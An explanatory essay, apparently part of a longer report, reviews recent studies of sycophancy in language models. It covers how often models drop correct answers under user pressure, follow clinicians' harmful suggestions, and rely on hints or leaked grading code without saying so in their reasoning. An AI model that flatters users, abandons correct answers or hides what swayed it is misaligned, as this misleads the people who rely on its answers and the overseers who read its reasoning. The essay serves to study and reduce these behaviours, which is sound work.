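In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models roughly 3,000 questions with definite answers. They recorded each model's unaided answer, then asked again, adding a line such as "I think the answer might be..." and a wrong option the model had not chosen. Each model had to answer directly in one version and reason step by step in the other. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the user's wrong answer.

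| Model | Unaided answer right, direct reply | Unaided answer right, with reasoning | Unaided answer wrong, direct reply | Unaided answer wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.45% | 1.33% | 13.35% | 6.96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.08% | 17.23% | 25.23% | 45.26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.94% | 14.48% | 43.14% | 25.40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.08% | 23.92% | 61.43% | 26.53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.29% | 8.19% | 53.82% | 20.02% |
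| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.54% | 25.07% | 72.57% | 34.88% |

Reasoning made five models less likely to adopt the suggested answer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about twice as likely to. Adoption is less worrying in the columns for wrong unaided answers, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. A model that was wrong was also probably less sure of its answer, which is a good reason to consider someone else's.

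On another 3,000 or so items without definite answers, such as everyday moral dilemmas, models sided with the user much more often, with or without reasoning.

Feng and colleagues also examined how traces from three small open models reached the user's answer. On questions with definite answers, the most common fault was that the trace supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the user's. For example, a model might work out that gravity still acts on the ball and then write "so the answer is B." Less often, the model miscalculated or made up a fact that led to the user's answer. On questions of opinion, it usually listed the advantages of the user's option and left out the drawbacks. Small models make many mistakes anyway, so some of the miscalculations and made-up facts may be ordinary errors that happened to lead to the user's answer.

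These models are old, and only o3-mini is a reasoning model. o3-mini reasons before it replies even when told to answer directly, so its row compares visible reasoning with hidden reasoning.

### What reasoning does in current models

Tests of newer models suggest that reasoning protects a model mainly when it lets the model solve the problem. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave eight current models logic puzzles, then insisted on a wrong answer for three turns. A program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to rule out each wrong answer. With reasoning switched off, the models ended up adopting the wrong answer 6.4 percent of the time when one clue was enough to rule it out and 48 percent of the time when it took 12 or 16.

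Most of the models that gave in on the harder puzzles didn't have a right answer to abandon. They adopted the user's answer in 3.5 percent of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5 percent of those about puzzles they couldn't. Yang and colleagues then ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna again at maximum reasoning. Both now solved nearly all the harder puzzles, and their adoption rates fell from 19.2 and 12.5 percent to zero. (Some of Sonnet's longest replies ran out of room. In the conversations that were complete at both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 points.)

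Reasoning helped less reliably when there was nothing to check. When users pressed for approval of a personal choice, maximum reasoning cut Sonnet's endorsements from 44.2 to 25.2 percent but left Luna's at about 90 percent.

In the puzzle test, the user objected after the model's first reply and was always wrong. A model that can't solve a puzzle might be justified in deferring to users who are often right, but this test couldn't show whether it is.

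*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the student's, with less encouraging results. The study added "I believe the answer is Yes" or "I believe the answer is No" to 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite could answer yes, no or uncertain. When the user's belief was wrong, reasoning made all three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to "uncertain", but more likely to switch from "uncertain" to the user's wrong answer, which Qwen did 56.1 percent of the time. Reasoning made DeepSeek and Doubao less likely to switch from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, but made Qwen more likely to do so.

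The rates for "uncertain" answers are hard to compare, because the questions a model is still uncertain about after reasoning are probably not the ones it is uncertain about when it answers immediately. Still, the result fits with the results on puzzles. More thinking can solve a puzzle, because the puzzle contains all the information needed, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. In that case, the user's belief may be the only thing left to decide the answer.

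*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found only a weak link between how well models did without a suggestion and how well they resisted a wrong one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers, but became highly vulnerable when the wrong answer came with a model-written justification.

### Finding the sentence where a trace turns

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the point in a trace where a model commits itself to the user's answer. They used four small reasoning models and multiple-choice science questions. Their method works like this:

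1. Ask the model each question ten times with no suggestion, and keep the questions it gets right more than half the time.
2. Write a conversation in which a user talks about a personal stake in the topic or doubts about it, then asks the question and suggests a wrong answer.
3. Save the model's trace and split it into sentences.
4. Cut the trace just before one of the sentences, let the model continue from there 20 times, and count how often it reaches the right answer.
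5. Do the same with the trace cut just after that sentence, and compare.

If $\mathrm{acc}(k)$ is the share of continuations that end at the right answer when the model keeps its first $k$ sentences, the effect of sentence $k$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}(k-1) - \mathrm{acc}(k).$$

If 15 of 20 continuations are right without the sentence and 4 of 20 are right with it, its effect is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. The researchers count a sentence as pivotal if its effect is at least 0.5 in either direction. With 20 continuations in each condition, chance alone rarely produces a difference that large.

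In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favored the right answer. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the tsunami and wrote that it was leaning toward the user's answer. At that sentence, the log odds of the right answer over the user's fell from 5.4 to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220 to 1 for the right answer to 11 to 1 against it.

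The most detailed results come from an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama. Of its traces that ended at the user's answer, 87 percent contained at least one pivotal sentence, compared with 13 percent of those that ended at the right answer. Wrong conclusions therefore often depended on a single sentence, unlike right ones, which usually had several steps behind them. The sentences that turned the model toward the user's answer tended to come 5 to 15 percent of the way into the trace, or within the first three sentences of a 20-sentence trace. About 41 percent of them gave plausible but incorrect reasoning, and 22 percent treated the user's suggestion as a constraint on the answer. The preprint version, *Sycophantic Anchors* by Duszenko (2026), adds that the word "user" appeared ten times as often in these sentences as in those that turned the model toward the right answer.

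Duszenko and colleagues report 1,822 pivotal sentences, or about 13 for each trace that had any, which is surprisingly many because traces averaged only about 20 sentences. Accuracy can fall by 50 percentage points at most twice before it has to recover, so it must have dropped and recovered repeatedly in these traces, unless the researchers didn't follow their own definition when counting. This makes the finding that models commit early less certain.

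They also argue that agreement builds up as the model writes, rather than being settled by the prompt. They trained simple classifiers to detect agreement from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were right 55 to 68 percent of the time at the end of the prompt (chance is 50 percent) and 73 to 78 percent of the time at the pivotal sentence. For the Llama-based model, most of the signal did appear during the reasoning. But for the smallest model, accuracy rose from 68.3 to 76.8 percent, so about two-thirds of what the classifier could detect above chance was there before the model wrote anything.

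Feng and colleagues examined three other small models and found that they also leaned toward the user's answer before writing their first word. Instructing the models to reason step by step weakened this lean. The most likely explanation is that the prompt biases the model toward the user's answer, and the model's first few sentences often determine whether that bias prevails. If so, a model that looks for objections only at the end of its trace is probably doing so too late.

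These results may not be much evidence about the effect of the student's plain "I think it's B." Duszenko and colleagues built long, emotional conversations because just adding a wrong suggestion to the question rarely worked on their models.

### Giving a model its own reasoning back

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2 Reasoning, on questions about images such as clock faces, pathology slides and math diagrams. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, then added a wrong answer. They found no consistent relationship between the length of a reasoning trace and whether the model gave in. The correlations were weak, positive in some models and negative in others.

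This correlation can't show what would happen if the same model thought for longer about the same question, since models tend to write more on hard questions. But it does mean a long trace isn't a sign that a model has resisted the user's answer.

Stating the wrong answer flatly drew the most agreement, while saying it with firm conviction drew some of the least. Dubois and colleagues found the opposite order on debatable questions. Perhaps a flat statement beside an image reads as a fact about the image, whereas "I'm convinced" marks the answer as an opinion.

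Islam and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning caused the wrong answers. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried, and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. They kept the image and the user's message, and had the model write only a final answer. This restored the correct answer in 79.2 percent of cases on the math diagrams, but only 31.4 percent on the pathology slides.

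The math result is good evidence that the user's message caused errors by changing the model's reasoning, although a model could also recover by copying the conclusion of the restored trace. That makes the pathology result more surprising, because the models were given correct reasoning and still mostly gave the user's answer. A math solution contains steps that lead to one answer and exclude the others, while a trace about a slide may contain little more than the model's impression of the slide, which the user has just contradicted.

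A model that solves the problem before considering the user's answer is therefore probably most likely to drop its own answer when its only reason for it is "it looks that way to me."

### How clinicians' suggestions change a model's diagnoses

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete evidence on how reasoning settings matter on realistic problems. The study tested eight models at various settings, 21 combinations in all, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each combination worked on every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the model received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and suitable next steps. In the third, the list lacked the right diagnosis, and the next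 steps were ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The instructions told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

Expert input made models list the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and misleading input made them list it 5.4 points less often. If clinicians' lists contain the right diagnosis with probability $r$, showing them to the model changes its success rate by an average of

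$$20.4r - 5.4(1-r)$$

points, which is positive whenever $r$ is above about 21 percent. That looks like a strong case for using the clinician's answer from the start. But the gain comes in cases where the clinician had already thought of the right diagnosis, and a model can get much of it by copying, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. The loss comes in cases where the clinician had missed it and most needed a second opinion.

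The study also supports the finding from the trial by Everett and colleagues that an AI's "independent" list of diagnoses often repeated the clinician's. Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times on each of 67 answers that clinicians had submitted in that trial. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 8.3 percent of runs when it was given only the case, and in 79.4 percent when it was also given the clinician's answer.

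More reasoning reduced the effect of misleading input on some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Qwen3 lost 11.7 points in its ordinary version and 3.9 in its reasoning version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points with no clear pattern across settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either setting.

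The researchers also tested how the models responded to a clinician who disputed their diagnosis. Without reasoning, when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it switched 86.4 percent of the time. It gave up a right diagnosis 45.7 percent of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. With more reasoning, these rates fell to 26.3 and 6.2 percent. GPT-5 became more selective, going from about twice to about four times as likely to accept a good correction as a bad one. But it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the good corrections, perhaps partly because the cases it still got wrong after more reasoning were harder.

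So reasoning can make a model stubborn as well as careful.

The effect of the clinician giving reasons also varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7 percent of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and 16.5 percent when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the correct diagnosis less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9 percent) than when the clinician gave none (73.9 percent). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgment.

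The models repeated dangerous advice too. Of the next steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, the models on average repeated 32.1 percent at least once in 20 runs, but only 5.3 percent in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the advice that appears in most runs would remove most of these steps, but also some of the helpful advice. A simpler remedy was to add a line in which the clinician admits to being unsure. In the three models tested, this reversed most or all of the loss caused by misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

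### Whether the trace shows the user's influence

A reader could discount a model's agreement if the model always wrote "I'm choosing B because the user did." Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether early reasoning models disclosed this kind of influence. They asked each question with and without one of seven kinds of cue, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer. Another model then judged whether the trace described the cue's effect. When the cue was a Stanford professor's answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its effect 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. When the user objected with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", a description of the effect almost never appeared in any model's trace.

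A replication in July 2026 tested thirty models with six kinds of hint and found that all of them still followed some hints. A user's wrong opinion had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, but leaked grading code had a much larger one. All thirty models were also less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was right than when it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that a model can rely less on a hint to justify its answer when the hint is correct, so it has less to disclose. Suppose a model would have answered B to the physics question, but the student suggests C, which is correct. Reading C might lead the model to use the fact that gravity still acts at the top, and it can then write a sound argument for C without mentioning the student. If the student suggests a wrong answer, no sound argument supports it, so to give that answer the model has to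 make up a flawed one or openly rely on the student.

The test can also count an independent correction as a hidden influence. It can detect that a model followed a correct hint only on questions the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get those right on a second try without a hint. Removing questions that a model ever solved on its own in five tries cut the median gap to 19 points, so these corrections explain only part of the gap. The results for correct hints are also noisy because most models initially got few questions wrong.

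A model can mention a suggested answer without relying on it, as in "The user says B, but gravity still acts, so it's C", and it may rely on one without mentioning it, as in "The velocity is zero, so the acceleration is zero". *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore told its judges to count traces in which the hint was a reason for the final answer, but not those in which the model brought it up only to question it or check it independently. But the judges read only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so they would have missed a later admission.

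Judges disagree even with a clear rule. In the July replication, an older judge model found far fewer admissions than a newer one in the same traces. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly concluded that the answer was C and repeatedly noted that the leaked grading code gave B, then finally answered B. The newer judge classified R1 as having relied on the leak, and the older one classified it as not having done so. Many newer models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, which could leave out an admission that the full trace contains.

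A model can resist a user's answer without mentioning it, so silence about the answer isn't evidence that it influenced the model. Feng and colleagues looked at cases in which a model adopted the user's answer when it replied directly but kept its own when it reasoned first. In most of those reasoning traces, the model never mentioned the user's answer.

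## How much weight the user's expertise deserves

In the diagnosis tests by Lopez and colleagues, a clinician's suggestions helped models when the clinician had found the right diagnosis and hurt them otherwise. A model has no way to distinguish these cases in advance, so it can only weigh the reasons to think this user is right.

Suppose a doctor writes, "I think it's appendicitis, so let's operate." She may have examined the patient and felt something that isn't in the written record, and she may be better than the model at judging what the symptoms mean. Both are reasons to think appendicitis is more likely. She and the patient also have the right to decide whether to operate, but that right isn't evidence about the diagnosis.

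The user's right to decide affects what the model should help with, but it isn't evidence about the facts. A patient with appendicitis is entitled to wait rather than have surgery, but preferring to wait doesn't make the appendix less likely to burst. Knowing the facts also doesn't make someone an authority on what to value. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, gives the example of an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads but has no special expertise in weighing infections against disruption to children's education.

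### New facts and better judgment

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. A "database expert" deserves deference because they have more information, and an "analyst expert" because they are better at assessing what the information supports.

People often defer on both grounds at once. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, takes the example of a local weather forecaster, who has more data than you do and knows better what to make of it. If she turns up drunk, she still has the data, but you shouldn't trust her reading of it. If you have secretly been seeding the clouds, she may reason perfectly well and still be wrong, because she doesn't know about the seeding. When she puts the chance of rain at 5 percent, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew what you know. Elga writes this as

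$$P(H \mid \text{adviser has } P') = P'(H \mid X),$$

where $H$ is the claim, $P'$ stands for the adviser's probabilities and $X$ is whatever you know that she doesn't. A model can be in the same position. If the doctor proposes appendicitis and page 40 of the record mentions that surgeons took out the patient's appendix in 2009, the model shouldn't defer to her, however good she is. It should tell her about page 40.

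The two kinds of expertise affect the likelihood ratio differently. If the user has a new fact, the ratio can be as large as that fact justifies. If the user has only judged the same evidence better, as with the two meteorologists who had the same data, hearing the answer can at most bring the model to what that evidence supports.

### A doctor who has read the case and a doctor who has seen the patient

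Suppose a written case describes a day of abdominal pain, some nausea and a mild fever. Read correctly, it supports either a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance of appendicitis, and the model is 80 percent sure that 20 is the right reading. If $w$ is the probability that 60 is right, the model's estimate is

$$60w + 20(1-w)$$

percent, which comes to 28 percent when $w$ is 0.2.

A doctor who has read only the same page now proposes appendicitis because she thinks 60 is the right reading. If she reads such cases correctly 80 percent of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the model's, $w$ rises to 0.5 and the estimate to 40 percent. A more accurate reader would raise the estimate further, but not above 60 percent, even if she never misread a case.

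Now suppose she has examined the patient. Among patients whose written case looks like this one, she proposes appendicitis for 80 percent of those who have it and 10 percent of those who don't. Her proposal then has a likelihood ratio of 8.

| What the doctor has done | Likelihood ratio for appendicitis | Chance of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 28% |
| Read the case, right 80% of the time | 1.7 | 40% |
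| Read the case, right 95% of the time | 2.9 | 53% |
| Read the case, always right | 3.9 | 60% |
| Examined the patient | 8 | 76% |

The written case sets no ceiling on the last row, and a scan could push the figure well above 90 percent.

A user can supply a useful fact without being a good judge of what it means. A medical student who reports that a patient's pain gets worse when she stops pressing on the abdomen has told the model something useful, even if she diagnoses a stomach bug. Asking "What did you find?" is therefore often more useful than asking "How sure are you?" Once the model has the finding, though, it shouldn't give the diagnosis full weight as separate evidence, because the diagnosis is partly based on the finding.

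In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors and the AI read the same written cases, so the doctors had only their judgment to add, and the AI working alone outscored them. That is a reason to give less weight to a doctor's opinion of a written case, but it is little evidence about a doctor who has seen the patient in person. Similarly, a programmer's claim that "the bug is in the parser" deserves more weight if they have stepped through the failing run than if they have skimmed the code.

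### Why a title is weak evidence

All of this assumes that the model knows who it is talking to, but usually it has only the user's word. Worsnip contrasts two definitions of an expert. The first is anyone with the public status of an authority, which is easy to recognize but doesn't guarantee reliability. The second is someone with a record of being right, which justifies trust but is hard for outsiders to check, because they need some other way of knowing the right answers, and if they have that they hardly need the expert.

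A chatbot can't see a user's medical license and rarely has a record of their past answers. It has a good deal of medical knowledge, so it can check some of what the user writes, but it can't check what happened at the bedside.

As a rough calculation, suppose 5 percent of the people who ask about such cases are doctors who have examined the patient, and 60 percent of those doctors mention it. If 2 percent of everyone else falsely claims the same, 61 percent of the people who make the claim are telling the truth. Suppose also that those who make it falsely propose appendicitis for 50 percent of patients who have it and 40 percent of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is then about 3.2 for someone who claims to be an examining doctor, compared with 8 for someone who really is one. If 10 percent of everyone else makes the claim, the ratio for claimants drops to about 1.7.

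A job title is weaker evidence of expertise the more people claim it falsely, and a model that defers to titles gives people a reason to do that. A hospital can avoid the problem by having clinicians log in, so that the software supplies the user's role.

Specific detail in a message is harder to fake than a professional title. Few laypeople would write "guarding in the right lower quadrant, white count 14", and if the details are true, they are also evidence about the diagnosis, whatever the user's expertise. Such details are easier to fake now that another chatbot can supply them. Stated uncertainty also helps. "About 70 percent appendicitis, otherwise probably an ovarian cyst" tells the model how confident the user is, gives it an alternative to test, and suggests that the user has considered more than one possibility.

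The user's reasons are the most useful, because the model can check them instead of trusting the person. In coding, the model can often also run the user's example itself, so the user's job title matters little.

But models also respond to text that only looks like a reason. Shapira and colleagues challenged Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after it had answered questions correctly. It gave in 38 percent of the time when the user simply insisted on a wrong answer, and 72 percent of the time when the user added a line such as "The relevant principle points to" that answer, without naming a principle. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were about 85 percent and 90 percent.

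### Should a model ever defer completely?

Some philosophers think a layperson should set their own judgment aside once they have found a real expert. As Worsnip presents the argument, people overrate their own reasoning, so they get closer to the truth by adopting the expert's view than by mixing in their own. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, argues for a weaker kind of deference, at least in court and wherever people have to justify their reliance on experts publicly. On this view, the expert's word is evidence, weighted by how reliable the expert is.

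Absurd answers are the main difficulty for complete deference. Elga would believe his forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted a rain of eggplants he would conclude that she was crazy. To react that way, he has to keep using some judgment of his own.

The case for complete deference is stronger when the listener can't assess the evidence at all. A model that can't open a scan has no reading of its own to combine with the radiologist's. With a written physics problem, the model can usually work out its own answer, so the weaker kind of deference suits it better. It can still adopt the user's answer if the user is reliable enough and its own work was shaky.

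### How models respond to titles

Users' claims about their own skill don't seem to affect models' answers much. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7 percent of the time on average. The rate varied by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model, whether the user claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced.

Models respond more to someone else's rank than to the user's. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) attributed answers to people of varying seniority, from high school students to professors in mathematics, from first-year students to senior counsel in law, and from medical students to board-certified physicians in medicine. Right answers raised accuracy more when they came from senior people, and wrong answers lowered it more. Models could also become more confident after a senior person had misled them. Reasoning models were about as susceptible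 as other models.

Justified updating would produce a slope like this, because professors are right more often than high school students. Whether the slope is too steep depends on how often professors are wrong on such questions and how confident the model was initially.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) offers two explanations for why users' claims about their own expertise had so little effect in the 2025 study. That study paired expertise levels with subjects at random, so a novice in statistics might give an opinion about quantum computing. Its users also stated their own expertise, which models may discount because any user can do so.

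In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) compared the two kinds of claim directly. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a wrong answer with either "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure" or "According to the verified source". The table shows how much each phrase raised the rate of wrong answers in five of the models.

| Model | Self-described expert | "Verified source" |
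|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −3.1 points | +34.5 points |
| Grok-4.20 | +0.8 | +79.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +20.8 | +79.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +15.2 | +78.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −1.4 | −0.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 ignored the self-described expert but were swayed by the mention of a "verified source". Only Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both. Doubting the expert makes sense if anyone can claim expertise, but the "verified source" was just as unsupported, since the prompt neither named nor quoted it. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 seem to have learned to doubt only the first kind of claim. The self-described experts in this comparison were always wrong, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would also ignore a real expert who was right.

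### The same wrong answer from users, experts and tools

Shapira and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of sources. They gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had judged most plausible. The sentence credited the option to the user, an acquaintance, a professor or other expert, a textbook or similar reference, or several independent sources. In a further version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong option.

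Every kind of source influenced the models. Credible sources did so much more often than a user saying "I believe the answer is", and official tool results were among the most influential. The user had slightly more influence than an acquaintance ("I asked someone else, and they said..."). When a professor backed one wrong answer and the user backed another, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the professor's.

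The researchers also described the source as right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, and models followed it more often as the figure rose. They were right to, because a more accurate source gives stronger evidence. On a question with ten options, if the source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong ones, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 when it is right 20 percent of the time and 81 when it is right 90 percent of the time.

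Another experiment tested whether models agree with users in order to please them. The prompt had two versions, one in which the user would see the answer and could respond, and one in which only a private grader would see it. Both versions specified that only factual correctness counted. The user's wrong belief moved the models' answers by about the same amount in both. The models understood the difference, since they answered questions about it correctly and used it in a small points game where the best move depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

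This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to whoever was watching. Training for approval could still have produced the habit, because a habit can persist when nobody is there to approve.

All of these prompts asked for a single-letter answer, so the results may not apply to a model that reasons at length before answering.

### Resisting users and resisting good sources

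When Shapira and colleagues mixed corrections in with the misleading suggestions, Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of answers from users who offered no support for them and 27 percent from sources described as reliable. Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 percent. Opus would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it barely distinguished the reliable sources from the unsupported users. Sonnet showed a larger gap of 20 points, but still adopted most of the unsupported users' answers.

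Opus may have been surer of its answers, which would make any challenge less likely to change them, and sticking to a confident answer can be warranted. The averages also mix corrections with misleading suggestions, so they don't show whether the 27 percent were mostly the right ones to accept. The effect of instructions is harder to explain by differences between models, because it compares each model with itself. Telling a model not to defer to users also made it follow reliable sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four current models and 0.90 for two small open ones).

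### Do the two kinds of deference share weights?

Shapira and colleagues then looked inside the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets, and the researchers wanted to find the ones that support giving in to users. The procedure was:

1. Collect 512 cases in which the model had abandoned a right answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt.
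2. Estimate how much less likely those replies would become if a given weight $w$ were zero. With $\ell$ for the loss, which is higher when a reply is less likely, the estimate is $-w\,\partial \ell/\partial w$.
3. Exclude the weights that matter most for ordinary questions and instructions.
4. Set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remain to zero.

Zeroing these weights, about one in ten million, reduced how often Llama gave in on new questions with similar wording from 57.4 to 37.5 percent, and how often Qwen did from 51.3 to 29.4 percent. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected weights kept scores on reading, knowledge and coding tests close to where they had been. A system prompt asking Llama to avoid being overly agreeable cut its rate to 21.8 percent, but also lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 57.0 to 35.9.

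None of the 512 cases mentioned an outside source, yet the pruned models also became less responsive to sources. The table shows how much a claim changed the log odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer, model was right | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer, model was wrong | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

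In Llama, pruning cut the useful movement by 53 percent and the harmful movement by only 35 percent. Pruning worked better in Qwen, where it cut the useful movement by 25 percent and the harmful movement by 42 percent.

The researchers also repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights it found, 39 percent in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen were among those already found for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85 and 70 percent, while searching for weights involved in recalling facts gave about 1 percent. So the two behaviors use many of the same weights, but far from all.

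The shared part could be as basic as registering that the prompt endorses an answer. A model has to do this before it can weigh the answer, so damage to this step would weaken its response to every speaker. A separate part could still depend on who is speaking.

Kumar and Chopra found signs of such a part in three larger open models. They recorded the model's internal activity with and without an endorsement, and took the average difference as a "direction", one for sources and one for users. They then removed each direction $v$ from the activity $h$ while the model answered:

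$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. The two directions were also clearly separate in GPT-OSS-20B, but less so in OLMo-3.1-32B, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users by 37 points, about as much as removing the user direction did.

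The source and user directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the presence of an endorsement and a small remainder represents who made it, which would also fit the partial overlap in weights. If so, a developer might be able to make a model less ready to accept a user's bare assertion without making it less ready to accept a textbook's. But Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether their altered models still accepted correct information from sources, which is where Llama lost the most in the pruning experiment.

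## What training should reward

Removing weights or directions changes a model after training. A developer could instead reward different behavior during training. The developer would then have to decide how much a user's answer should count, and make sure that the reward produces that behavior and not some other.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) is a public set of instructions that the company trains its models to follow. Its section on sycophancy covers the physics student's case. When a question is objective, the facts in the reply "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". If the user adds an opinion, the model may ask about it or sympathize with it, but it shouldn't change its position "solely to agree with the user".

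These two rules differ slightly. If "I think it's B" is just part of the phrasing, the first rule gives it no weight. The second forbids only one reason for changing position, so the model may still change because the student's answer is evidence. The section's examples concern a definition, a haiku and a choice between two presidents, so they don't show how to treat a user who may know the answer better than the model.

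In a closer example from the same document, a user claims that the Earth is flat and adds that the horizon looks flat. The document recommends that the model agree that it does and explain that the Earth is too large for anyone on the ground to see the curve. The model accepts the observation and rejects the conclusion, as it should with the phone taped inside the ball. If the user just insists, the model keeps its answer and doesn't argue further.

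OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a later update to the document, on August 18, 2026, that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why is the acceleration zero at the top?" has such a premise.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid flattery and empty validation, hold beliefs with calibrated confidence, and be willing to disagree with experts. Calibration seems closer to warranted updating than OpenAI's rule about phrasing, because a calibrated model has to give weight to a user who is usually right.

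Written guidance doesn't guarantee the behavior it describes. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the document yet. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such guidance, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's instructions prohibited sycophancy.

### Why people's ratings can reward agreement

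Developers have long trained chatbots on human ratings. People compare pairs of replies, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. A rater who doesn't know the physics may well prefer "Yes, it's B" to a correction.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) examined whether people prefer replies that match their views, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose.

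"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of several replies. The model picked less truthful replies than it did when its prompt included an explicit request from the user for the truth. But optimizing replies against the preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, so human preference ratings explain only part of sycophancy.

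When a question has a definite answer, a developer can check the reply automatically instead of using ratings. What the model learns about users then depends on what the check rewards.

### Rewarding the same answer with and without the suggestion

One option is consistency training. The model first answers a question $x$ on its own, which produces a reply $y$. The developer then adds a proposed answer $a$ to the question and trains the model to give the same reply anyway, by minimizing

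$$-\log P(y \mid x, a), \qquad y \sim P(\cdot \mid x).$$

On average, this loss is smallest when the model gives each reply the same probability with $a$ as without it. The model therefore learns to apply a likelihood ratio of 1 to every proposed answer, whoever proposed it.

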